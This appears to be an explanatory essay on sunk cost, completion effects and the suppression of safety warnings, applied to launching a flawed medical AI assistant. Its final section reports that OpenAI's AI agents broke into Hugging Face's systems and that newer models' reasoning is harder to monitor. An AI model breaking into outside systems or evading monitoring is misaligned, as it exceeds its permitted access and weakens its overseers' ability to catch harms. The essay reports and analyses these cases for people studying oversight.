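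Money may commit people to a project more than the time or effort they put into it. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated earlier work that had found a weaker effect for time and, with 821 American participants, again found a difference in one of their studies. Researchers dispute whether mental effort has any such effect, and Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to find one. The engineers' months of work may therefore commit the company less than the $8 million does, although a few minutes of effort in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a year of work on a product.

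### Nearness to completion

The students who wanted to finish the radar-proof plane had spent 90% of the budget and completed 90% of the work. Several of the early experiments tied spending to progress in this way, so nobody could tell which kept people going. If progress was the reason, the experiments had found a completion effect, which is the tendency to continue a project because it is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent.

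*The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (Conlon and Garland, 1993) separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of nearness to completion. In its second experiment, 226 business students read a story like the one about the plane, again with a better rival product on the market. The company had spent either $1 million or $9 million, and its engineers reported that the project was either 10% or 90% complete. The students then said how likely they were to approve the next $1 million. The third column, which is not from the experiment, shows what finishing would cost if each remaining percentage point of the work cost as much as those already completed.

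| Spent so far | Share complete | Implied cost to finish | Likelihood of approving $1 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39% |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59% |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58% |

Spending nine times as much made no difference, but being nearly finished added almost 20 points. A larger experiment with 582 students showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap of about 13 points between projects 10% and 90% complete. In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) then tested experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, and again found a strong completion effect but no typical sunk cost effect.

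Conlon and Garland regard the completion effect as no more rational than the sunk cost effect. They suggest that finishing replaces making money as the goal. But the third column shows that the students had a good reason to prefer nearly finished projects, because these cost much less to finish. A manager who looked only forward would prefer them too. However, the students treated a project that needed another $81 million like one that needed $9 million, which such a manager would not do. They seem to have responded to the percentage without working out what it implied. That shortcut is reasonable if the percentage is right, but it can be costly if somebody has overestimated how much of the project is complete.

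The larger experiment also varied the news about the competitor. Half the students read that the rival's product was worse than theirs, and the completion effect was just as strong for them. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the project being in trouble, which makes it more relevant than most escalation findings to a harmful product that customers want. The news made a bigger difference than progress did. Students were 77% likely to approve the money when the rival's product was worse and 54% likely when it was better, so they still took the market into account when the project was nearly complete.

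Being close to completion may have made the students complacent. On a scale of 0 to 100, students whose project was 10% complete rated the rival's threat at 67, and those whose project was 90% complete rated it at 58. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant in the second experiment. If the effect is real, executives close to a launch might judge a safety problem to be less serious than they would have earlier in the project, but neither experiment measured judgements about harm.

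One analysis of information systems projects compared four theories of why some escalate. The completion effect did best, correctly classifying more than 70% of both the escalated and the non-escalated projects. Spending probably still has some effect. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* examined tasks in which subjects wait out a delay to get a reward. Whether they gave up depended on both the time left and the time they had already waited, and nearness to the reward alone would not explain the effect of time already waited.

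### New kinds of product

In most of these experiments people decide once, whereas a product in development usually goes through several reviews. For the dissertation *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) had 285 business people from executive MBA programmes review a failing product three times. All of them received the same forecasts, but Schmidt varied whether they had started the project themselves, whether the product was highly innovative, and how credible the source of the forecasts was.

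Participants were generally more willing to continue if they had started the project or if the product was innovative. Their commitment fell from one review to the next as the bad news accumulated, but responsibility and innovativeness mattered as much at the last review as at the first. The credibility of the source made no difference. This suggests that executives may not pay more attention to a more distinguished tester, though one experiment on sales forecasts can't settle the question.

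Participants could have had a sound reason for being influenced by a product's innovativeness. Forecasts for a new kind of product are usually less reliable, so a poor one leaves more room for hope and should worry a manager less than the same forecast for a familiar product. This reasoning applies poorly to safety, because testers with little experience of a new kind of system may have missed dangers as easily as they exaggerated them.

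### Which effects hold up

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 estimates from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. Overall, they found a clear sunk cost effect. It was larger among students and young people, and familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it. For things already paid for, the effect faded over time. Another analysis pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs and escalation and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology.

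These averages are hard to reconcile with Conlon and Garland, who found almost no effect of spending once they had separated it from progress. Part of the explanation is that pooling experiments does not remove a confound. If spending and progress rose together in many of the experiments, their average will include the completion effect, however that average is labelled. Students, who show the strongest effects, are also over-represented in this research.

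Results are less consistent when people act instead of answering a questionnaire. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging. They also cite a large field experiment in Zambia, where households that had paid more for a water purifier used it no more than those that had paid less. However, diners who paid full price at a pizza buffet ate more slices than those who paid half.

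Of the four causes, nearness to completion has the best support from experiments that isolated it, though some of this effect is good sense. Responsibility comes next. Its effect held up in a large preregistered replication and in a game with real stakes, though people do not seem to commit more to a failure in the way Staw described. Money spent has a clear average effect, but much of it may come from progress. The evidence for novelty comes almost entirely from Schmidt's experiment. None of these effects was large enough to make everyone persist, and in the experiments that varied the news, participants usually took it into account.

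### How other people see those who persist

Managers also have to think about how stopping will look. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, recruited 3,888 American adults for three experiments on this. In the first, people read about a chief executive whose product was 90% developed when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive as having more integrity and goodwill if the company finished the product than if it cut its losses. The difference in ratings of the executive's ability fell just short of statistical significance.

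The second experiment tested whether people would act on those opinions when money was involved. Each of 602 people learned what another player had decided in the same scenario, and could then send that player some of a bonus. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the other player could return part of it. People sent 29% more to players who had chosen to finish the product than to those who had chosen to stop. The third experiment, with 1,589 people in the final analysis, suggested that they had some reason to send more. Players who chose to persist were willing to return 35% of the money they received, compared with 31% for those who chose to stop.

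Umphres (2020) found that people rated those who persisted after an investment as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment. So observers seem to admire people for standing by a commitment, rather than for spending in general.

In the third experiment, some players knew that their partner would see their decision, but this made no detectable difference to how many persisted. If managers persist to impress others, we would expect them to do it more when watched. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. Or the players may have persisted for other reasons, with the good reputation as a by-product. In either case, letting executives decide in private would not obviously make it easier for them to stop.

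The players in this game were strangers and the stakes were small, whereas the vice-president has given a date to reporters and a hospital chain, which ought to make a reversal more embarrassing. But nobody in the scenario stood to be hurt by the inferior product. A hospital might well think better of a supplier that delayed a launch to protect patients, and concern for reputation would then strengthen the gate.

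### When persistence is reasonable

Continuing after bad news can be sensible, so *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* uses people's reasons for continuing to test whether a sunk cost effect is present. Most experiments record only what people decided.

Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that bad news proves failure only to someone with a credible standard, and his argument applies to Staw's exercise. Five years of poor results may show that a division is hopeless, or that $10 million was too little to turn it round. Staw gave no figures for what the next $20 million would earn, so the exercise has no correct answer. His students may have sent more to the struggling division because it seemed to need more. Conlon and Garland list earlier studies that fit this view. In those studies, people were more inclined to withdraw when results fell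 far short of the goal or when the news was a reliable sign of poor returns.

The ten dangerous answers in the testers' report are much less ambiguous than a division's profits, because anyone can check them against a pharmacist's handbook. Their meaning for the launch is more open to argument, since the executives can still question whether patients would ask the assistant such questions or act on its answers. Bowen's defence is stronger for harms that testers can only estimate than for those they can demonstrate.

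A manager can also benefit from continuing a project that is bad for the company. Roth and colleagues mention economists, including Duncan Simester and Juanjuan Zhang, who explain apparent bias by what managers know and their employers don't. Simester and Zhang's 2010 account of why bad products survive attributes the problem to managers' incentives. Suppose the vice-president will get a $200,000 bonus if the assistant sells well and nothing if the company cancels it. By September the vice-president privately thinks it has a 30% chance of selling well. Continuing is then worth an average of $60,000 to the vice-president, so even a clear-headed one would argue for it.

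The company could offer more than $60,000 for recommending cancellation, but then the vice-president would be paid for failure and would have less to gain from making the product succeed. To restore the incentive, the company would have to raise the success bonus, which makes continuing more attractive again. Simester and Zhang argue that a company may do best to tolerate some bad products. Their conclusion is about products that lose the company money. If the bonus depends on sales alone, a report that the assistant endangers patients lowers the bonus's expected value only if the harm also hurts sales.

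### What a demo sets off

The medicine company had spent very little by the day of the March demo, so the demo itself created hardly any sunk cost. It led to spending and gave a vice-president a personal stake, but a persuasive written plan would have done the same. If spending and that personal stake were the only causes of commitment, approving the assistant after a demo would weaken a later safety gate about as much as approving it after a forty-page proposal.

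Apparent completion is different because a demo can create it at once. The engineers told Conlon and Garland's students how much of the project was finished, and the students took the figure at face value. An executive who watches twenty perfect answers makes their own estimate, which is likely to be much too high. If each nine of reliability takes equal work, as Karpathy estimates, a system that is right 90% of the time is a third of the way to 99.9%, but it may look nine-tenths finished to an audience. The executives could therefore feel the pull to finish in March, when it normally comes at the end of a project. They would feel it even more strongly in September, when the testers ask for another six months.

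This pull would also work against a delay. Holding the assistant until May keeps its value and most of the money, but postpones completion. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured willingness to spend, not willingness to wait.

A demo also emphasises novelty, since the audience usually comes to see something no product has done before. Schmidt's results suggest that this could make managers more forgiving at each later review. Reputation adds to commitment only when somebody makes a promise to outsiders, and a company can hold a demo without inviting the press.

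A researcher could check whether demos have this special role by giving two groups of managers the same project, budget and launch date, but showing one group a demo and the other a written plan. If apparent completion is what matters, the demo group should think the product is closer to finished and be less willing to accept a delay when the safety report arrives. The difference should shrink if the engineers tell everyone at the start how much work remains.

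## Whether committed teams discount harm to other people

Few researchers have tested whether commitment works the same way when other people, such as the medicine company's patients, would be harmed, and their results conflict. Some found that people with more invested in a project were more willing to cheat or hide problems. Others found that people give less weight to money already spent when continuing would wrong someone. No one seems to have varied people's commitment to a product while holding its profits constant, then asked whether they would release it knowing that it could injure someone.

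### Why harm might be different

Injuries to patients can be harder for a company to see than financial losses, which appear in its accounts. Some people who receive a dangerous answer won't act on it, and those who do may fall ill weeks later without anyone connecting the illness to the assistant. An executive who wants to launch can therefore easily believe that no one will get hurt. It is also more painful to admit having built a product that poisons people than one that doesn't sell, so people have a stronger motive to defend their earlier decisions.

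On the other hand, injuries bring lawsuits and public blame, which an unprofitable product usually doesn't. Most people also dislike hurting others, even when they would lose something by stopping. Having already spent $8 million sounds like a much more respectable reason for finishing an aeroplane that nobody will buy than for giving patients dangerous advice.

Commitment could affect the decision in two ways, which the earlier rule for going on can separate. Suppose the executives launch if

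B − C − wH + k > S

where w is the share of the expected harm that they take into account and k is the extra pull of their commitment, in millions of dollars. They apply the same w to any harm that remains in the alternatives. On the invented figures for the assistant, the November launch is worth 9 − 10w + k to them and holding it for repairs is worth 5 − w. Executives who count all the harm would launch only if the pull were worth more than $5 million. Executives who feel no pull would launch if they counted less than 44% of the harm.

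The experiments on failing investments are about k, the pull that commitment adds toward continuing. Whether commitment also lowers w, the weight people give to harm to others, is a separate question. A company that cares only about profit could have a low w without any earlier commitment. An experimenter could separate these two effects by varying commitment and harm independently. If commitment only adds a pull, it should increase people's willingness to continue by about the same amount whether or not anyone could be hurt. If it makes them discount harm, the increase should be larger when someone could be hurt.

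### Experiments on cheating, concealment and harm

In *Ethical decision making*, Street, Robertson and Geiger (1997) proposed that people in escalation situations are more likely to choose unethical options. *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic and Krettenauer, 2025) describes several later tests of this idea. In one, Street and Street (2006) gave 155 business undergraduates a computerised investment task in which they could trade illegally on inside information. Students in an escalation situation, whose past investments had done poorly, were more likely to do so, as were students who believed that outside forces control what happens to them. Gender and a manipulative personality made no detectable difference.

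The insider trading result does not separate commitment from the wish for profit. Poor returns make illegal gains more tempting even to someone who had no part in the original investment. The harm from insider trading is also financial rather than physical, and it falls on people the trader will never meet. In a 2004 experiment closer to safety, people were less likely to report violations of environmental safety rules when more had been invested in the project. In a 2011 experiment, people concealed more information that could undermine a venture when more had been invested in it.

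Meyers and colleagues (2019) directly asked people whether they would continue a harmful project. Some participants imagined developing a medicine through experiments that killed laboratory monkeys, and others imagined bulldozing people's homes to build a highway. They then learned that another company had a better medicine, or that another agency had a better solution to the traffic, so finishing would probably achieve nothing. People were more willing to continue if most of the harm had already happened. A further group judged it more morally acceptable to use another 100 monkeys if 900 had already died than if none had.

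This is the best evidence that past investment can change how wrong a harmful act seems. Nobody in these stories had an obvious profit to protect. In the highway story, past investment also made more difference when the land held people's homes than when it belonged to the government, as we would expect if commitment makes people discount harm. The pattern was similar in the monkey story but not statistically significant. However, a project that has used 900 of 1,000 monkeys is also 90% complete, so the completion effect could explain much of the result.

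Hamzagic and Krettenauer found the opposite pattern when the past cost was only money. Money already spent had less effect on how likely people said they were to continue with a plan when continuing would be dishonest or unfair. The study asked 310 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to continue with everyday plans. In one story, the participant has a film ticket that was either free or cost $30, and then either learns that the film has bad reviews or remembers a promise to help a friend set up a child's birthday party. When a large sunk cost conflicted with honesty, people were more likely to give moral reasons for their decision than to mention the money. An earlier study by Hamzagic and others found that harm to other people reduced the sunk cost effect but did not eliminate it.

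These results are weaker evidence against the idea that spending makes people discount harm than they first appear. If hardly anyone would break a promise to a friend to see a film, whether it was free or cost $30, the price can make little difference. The participants also had no salary, launch date or public promise at stake.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Hamzagic and Krettenauer point out that the past investments in the monkey and highway stories were themselves harms. Someone who stops must accept that the monkeys died for nothing. In September, the medicine company has spent only money, so its executives are more like the people holding film tickets. If the company launches and some patients are hurt, the executives will be more like the highway builders, and may find withdrawing the assistant harder than delaying the launch would have been. Nobody has tested that prediction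 on a product.

### The Panalba boards

The best-known experiment on managers and lethal products is a role-play about an antibiotic called Panalba. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, based it on a real dispute between the drug company Upjohn and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Groups of seven, mostly management students with some executives on training programmes, played Upjohn's board at an emergency meeting set in August 1969. Almost 2,000 people from ten countries took part.

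The boards read that Panalba had been on the market for over 13 years and brought in 12% of the company's US income. Scientists estimated that it caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, because rival drugs offered the same benefits at about the same price without the serious side effects. An independent panel had unanimously recommended a ban, and the FDA was planning one. Each board had 45 minutes to decide whether to recall the drug, stop making it, stop promoting it, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it and use legal and political means to prevent the ban.

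Armstrong varied what the boards understood their duty to be.

| Version | Groups | Recalled the drug | Chose a middle option | Fought the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement of the board's duty | 57 | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Duty to all groups with a stake in the firm | 57 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Seats for customers, employees, suppliers and the public | 59 | 29% | 49% | 22% |

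Armstrong described the case to 71 other people in a questionnaire. Of these, 97% called fighting the ban irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have fought it as chairman. Yet most boards in the top two rows chose to fight it. Upjohn had also fought the ban, and it kept selling the drug abroad after the FDA forced the drug off the US market in 1970.

The boards in the bottom two rows also saw what each option would cost different groups. A recall would cost shareholders $20 million and customers nothing. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4 million and customers $33.8 million in deaths and illnesses for which they received no compensation. Boards that saw these figures without any new statement of duty fought the ban at least as often as boards that saw only the shareholders' losses, so the lack of an estimate of the harm cannot be the only reason boards fought the ban.

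Panalba doesn't test the effect of commitment, because Armstrong never varied how committed the board was. The company in the role-play is standing by a product it launched long ago, but the players had launched nothing and had learned about the drug only minutes earlier. One role, the vice-chairman, was president at the launch and still thinks the drug is good. He sat on every board except those in the bottom row, where Armstrong replaced him and three others with representatives of outside groups. Those boards fought the ban about as often as the boards above them. They recalled the drug more often, but Armstrong did not find the difference between the two versions statistically significant, and it could just as easily be due to the arrival of a customers' representative as to the vice-chairman's absence.

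Panalba is better evidence for the rival explanation, that companies release harmful products because someone else bears the harm. Profit and a conventional idea of a director's job were enough to produce a low w in people with almost no commitment of their own. The case also removed one of the main reasons for caution by telling the boards, with more certainty than a real board could have, that bad publicity was extremely unlikely to affect profits from Upjohn's other products.

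Armstrong noticed that many players seemed uncomfortable with their decision, and that some misread the information in ways that made the harm look smaller. This discounting seems to have come from the role they were playing rather than from prior commitment. The exercise could easily be adapted to test commitment by having half the boards first vote to launch the drug on promising early evidence and the other half inherit it, with the same profits and deaths in both cases.

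### Drug companies that keep going

Drug companies repeatedly decide whether to continue developing a drug, and their trials leave public records. New drugs normally go through three phases of human testing. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II checks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on a large scale. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They compared young firms, which usually had only one or two drugs in development and none on sale, with established firms that had many.

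| | Young firms | Established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved to Phase II within two years | 61% | 45% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Those drugs that then reached Phase III within three years | 14% | 35% |

Young firms went ahead more often, with drugs that turned out to be worse. The pattern was strongest in young firms with plenty of cash, which took 31 of 41 drugs into Phase II and only one of those into Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a rule much like the one above. A manager goes on if

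pX − I + b ≥ A

where p is the chance that Phase II succeeds, X is the payoff if it does, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the drug is worth if the firm stops. The term b is what the manager personally gains by continuing. For someone whose firm has only one drug, stopping may mean losing the firm. An established firm's managers can move on to another drug, so they have less reason to favour any particular one.

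Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also stand for excessive optimism, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. Having a single drug is also different from having become committed to it, since the founder of a one-drug firm has a great deal at stake from the first day. The two kinds of firm may start with different drugs, too. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons. Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether the young firms were pursuing more novel drugs or larger markets, and neither explained the gap.

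The young firms were too ready to enter Phase II, when the evidence was still thin, but they dropped most of the drugs once the poor tumour results arrived. Cost may have encouraged them to stop, since a Phase III trial cost about $86 million on average, against $24 million for Phase II. The poor results concerned how well the drugs worked, and the study did not test whether young firms were more tolerant of side effects.

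Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, come closer to isolating commitment. They examined whether unexpected delays in a Phase I or II trial affected the decision to continue, using more than 11,000 drug projects that had finished such a trial. A delay uses time and money without bringing the drug closer to completion, and it shortens the period of patent protection, so if anything it should make stopping more attractive. Instead, a one-standard-deviation increase in delay lowered the chance that the firm would stop by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. A typical delay of three months lowered it by only 0.6 points.

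Firms might have continued the delayed projects because those projects were better. To check, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by other trials crowding the hospitals involved, and found a similar effect. The effect was just as large in firms with more than ten drugs, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain it. It was about twice as large when the same chief executive ran the firm throughout the trial, although that difference narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. This fits the laboratory findings on personal responsibility. But Guenzel and Liu excluded trials that had missed their goals, so they did not study firms that continued after clear bad news.

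In the study, each extra month of delay was associated with about 1% more adverse event reports among drugs that reached the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. Persistence also helped some patients with rare diseases, which often have few other treatments. For drugs treating these diseases, a six-month delay raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a little over 10%.

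These are the only field data here that connect commitment with injury to outsiders, and they show no clear increase in injury. That may be partly because every firm, however committed, had to satisfy the FDA that its drug was safe and effective, which may have kept the worst drugs off the market. The medicine company's executives would face no such check if they alone made the November decision.

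## Why warnings fail to reach or move the people who decide

The executives can weigh the ten dangerous answers only if somebody tells them. Suppose the tester who found them has to go through a test lead, a product manager and the vice-president who sets the executives' agenda. Any of these people can hold the news back, soften it or leave it out of a summary. Even if the executives hear it in full, they can still launch.

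Researchers who study troubled software projects distinguish the mum effect, people's reluctance to report bad news upwards, from the deaf effect, decision-makers' failure to act on bad news that has reached them. Making it safer to speak up should reduce the mum effect, but it won't help much if executives don't act on the warnings they receive.

### Deciding whether to speak

Most experiments on the mum effect assume that a person judges whether somebody ought to report the problem, whether it is their own job to do so, and whether they will do it. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage silence would cause and how badly people on the project had behaved. Its model explained 24% of the variation in people's willingness to report, according to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007).

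Park ran three more experiments, and the first is the most relevant to safety because lives were at stake. 155 business students imagined working on software that was due to go live within a week and had a serious bug. For some, the software controlled a radiation machine and the bug gave patients lethal doses, while for others it managed people's savings and the bug bankrupted them. The bug would affect either 99% of users or one in a billion. The students rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to tell their boss.

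| | Bug kills patients | Bug bankrupts clients |
|---|---|---|
| Affects 99% of users | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Affects one user in a billion | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Making the harm about a billion times more likely raised the students' willingness to speak up by little more than a point. Making it fatal instead of financial raised willingness by about 0.4, which could be chance, and the students rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious. These results give no clear sign that testers speak up more readily when the danger is physical. The averages are all on the willing side of the scale, but the students had no real boss or job to lose, and the scenario assured them that they would face no personal liability.

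Students who described themselves as more moral were more willing to report, but those who generally liked talking to people were no more willing than others. A company therefore can't ensure that warnings reach decision-makers by hiring outgoing testers.

The second experiment examined blame and timing. 159 students found major defects either shortly before they were due to deliver a system or a year before. The defects were in their own module or in one from an outside supplier. Students were more willing to report when they could show that the fault wasn't theirs. An engineer on the medicine team might therefore find it easier to report a dangerous answer from a model the company had bought than one caused by the engineer's own code. A separate tester who built none of the system should find it easier still.

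An approaching deadline also made students somewhat more inclined to report a problem, because the problem seemed more worth reporting and more their own responsibility. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) suggests that managers could get more reports by stressing how little time is left to fix defects. Late warnings may therefore not be the easiest to lose, since staff may become more willing to speak up as a project nears completion, even if executives also become keener to finish it.

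The third experiment, which looked at the organisation, had 250 students imagine finding a bug that nobody else on the project knew about. Park varied whether the company had formal channels for feedback from below, whether the manager usually welcomed or rejected bad news, and whether top managers resembled the student in ethnicity, age and gender. All three affected whether students thought speaking up would be worthwhile and safe, but the manager's usual reaction mattered about three times as much as either of the others. Students who thought speaking up would be pointless or dangerous were much less willing to do it. The effect of the manager is more informative than this last result, because Park assigned the manager's reaction at random, while the questions about students' beliefs and their willingness to speak up were nearly the same.

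This is the most plausible way for an early demo to silence a tester. None of these experiments varied how committed the boss was, but a vice-president who has promised the product to reporters may be more likely to react badly to a safety problem. An auditor interviewed in *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) said it would probably be "career suicide" to tell an executive to kill a project that the executive had championed for years.

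If executives don't allow for the mum effect, they will find silence too reassuring. Suppose they start out 80% sure that the assistant is safe, and their testers use a test that flags 95% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. If every flag reached the executives, hearing nothing should make them 99% sure. If half the flags got lost on the way, it should make them only 88% sure. With a weaker test that flags 60% of unsafe systems and still 5% of safe ones, the two figures would be 90% and 85%, so executives who assume every flag reaches them can overestimate safety by more when the test is better.

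### What reviews filter out

A warning can be lost even when everyone passes on what they know. In *Anatomy of a decision trap in complex new product development projects*, Van Oorschot, Akkermans and Sengupta (2013) studied a failed product development project at a firm in Europe's semiconductor industry. They concluded that several "information filters" had blurred the team's view of how the project was really doing. Because the team did not realise it was in trouble, it repeatedly extended the current stage of work at the expense of later ones, and each extension made success a little less likely.

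The medicine company's reviews could filter the testers' findings in similarly ordinary ways. The test lead accurately reports that 99.5% of answers were safe. The product manager's status chart turns green at 99%, so the vice-president sees a green square. The chart also uses last month's results, because this month's are still being checked. Nobody has lied, but the executives don't know that the assistant recommended a dangerous dose.

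Extending early stages is a particular problem for safety because testing often comes near the end. Suppose the assistant also has a rarer fault that affects one answer in 2,000. With time to ask 2,000 random questions, the testers have a 63% chance of seeing it. If the developers overrun and the launch date stays fixed, the testers may have time for only 1,000 questions, and their chance falls to 39%. They may then have no warning to give. This is an extrapolation from Van Oorschot and colleagues, who studied one project that failed by its own standards. A single failure cannot show how often filters of this kind cause projects to fail.

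Filters are also necessary, because executives cannot read 2,000 answers. But a summary of averages is a poor way to report rare, severe harm. The testers could attach a page to every summary with the ten dangerous answers in full, whatever the colour of the square.

### Who gets heard

Researchers first noticed the deaf effect in interviews. Keil spoke to 42 auditors who monitored companies' software projects, and asked roughly 30 of them about blowing the whistle. Some had succeeded. One audit manager warned that a new system could crash the company's core business, took the case to the board, and got the project cancelled. Others described senior managers who ignored repeated reports. One had never seen a project "stopped dead" because of an audit report. These are the auditors' own accounts of projects they believed were in trouble, so they don't establish how often managers were wrong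 to ignore the warnings.

In one case, an auditor trying to convey how serious the situation was thought the executives did not believe it, largely because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager were telling them otherwise. An executive who hears three reassuring reports and one alarming one may reasonably believe the majority. But if all three managers got their information from the same project team, their reports amount to roughly one source.

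Warnings can also reach senior people and still change little. The US government's health insurance website had a disastrous launch on October 1, 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes press reports that outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March and that some senior White House officials had heard about it in April. Lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. After the launch, a White House spokesman said nobody had anticipated the size of the problems.

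*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) tested the deaf effect with a decision very like the one at a safety gate. 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. Management wanted the system in use, and the students had to choose between launching it and holding it for more tests. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was, and students who thought it relevant were more willing to change course. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people ignored messengers who lacked credibility or had no formal duty to report. Men were more likely than women to ignore the warning.

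These results conflict with Schmidt's experiment on new products, in which the credibility of a forecast's source made no difference. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Schmidt's participants could judge the forecasts for themselves, whereas a project leader who hears that software is faulty has to decide whether to believe it. The testers' report on the assistant falls between these two cases.

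*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) reports, from three experiments and a case study, that decision-makers tended to dismiss a warning as irrelevant if they already thought the project was unlikely to fail. An illusion of control also made them more likely to ignore it. A flawless demo could encourage both attitudes, leading executives to dismiss a warning without asking whether it is true. The study did not test the effect of watching a demo.

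Decision-makers may also be more likely to heed a warning from someone they see as a partner than from someone they see as an opponent, as Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) proposed in *Collaborative partner or opponent*. Later experiments suggest that this relationship also affects which remedies work. One of them, *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms*, found that decision-makers were more likely to heed a warning that mentioned what other people normally do in that situation. This worked better when the messenger was a partner rather than an opponent.

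Support from top management is a less reliable remedy. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* found that it had no significant overall effect on whether decision-makers heeded an auditor. In IIA's *Effectiveness of the internal audit function*, a researcher explains that support helps auditors whom managers see as opponents, but too much can make managers less willing to listen to auditors they see as partners. A safety tester who has worked well with the product team could therefore lose some influence if the chief executive backs them.

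A tester who sits with the product team will probably get a better hearing, but will also depend on the team's goodwill and may come to like the product. An outsider has less to lose by speaking up, but is easier to dismiss as an opponent. Keil's auditors disagreed about this trade-off. One recommended acting as "a team player instead of a policeman", while another said internal auditors could never be independent enough. The medicine company could use both, with an embedded tester to get problems fixed early and an outsider to report separately to the executives.

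### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is over what they shared and with whom, but it may affect whether their former colleagues report problems.

OpenAI said in a post on X that a thorough investigation found the three researchers it had fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety and oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted in good faith and within the norms of the time. They also deny leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

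Their three cases differ.

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the investigation went on.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept managers informed, and understood that senior people supported the work.
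- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for its removal when it was no longer needed, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. According to the letter, Wang told the executive within minutes.

The main factual disagreement is whether the policies were clear. If OpenAI's written rules plainly barred what Korbak and Balesni shared, it had a legitimate reason to act, since a company handling security incidents and unreleased models cannot let each employee decide what outsiders see. If it was still writing the rules, the dismissals punished people for guessing wrong. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) complain in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI repeated its accusation without providing more evidence. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the policies and the investigation's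 findings.

The letter does not say that the three lost their jobs for reporting a dangerous product, or that OpenAI ignored a particular warning from them. They say they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals, which is evidence against a strong mum effect at OpenAI before October. Neither side mentions an early demo. The case therefore can't be counted as an example of commitment overriding a warning.

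The researchers fear that colleagues who don't know what is allowed will stay silent, and Park's results make that fear reasonable. People judge whether it is safe to speak partly by how managers have reacted before. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, a colleague who hears about the dismissals but can't tell what the offence was may avoid a wide range of conversations, including ones that OpenAI would welcome. The letter asks the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce the uncertainty whoever was at fault.

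The same researchers worked on a problem that did reach senior leaders. AI developers partly monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and Korbak and colleagues say this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly said the same. Koch and the other two writers point out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Pachocki spoke of wanting to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's own documentation described Astra as harder to monitor, so the company knew about the problem when it released the model. It may have judged that other safeguards were enough, or it may have been unwilling to delay.

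### What whistleblower law can do

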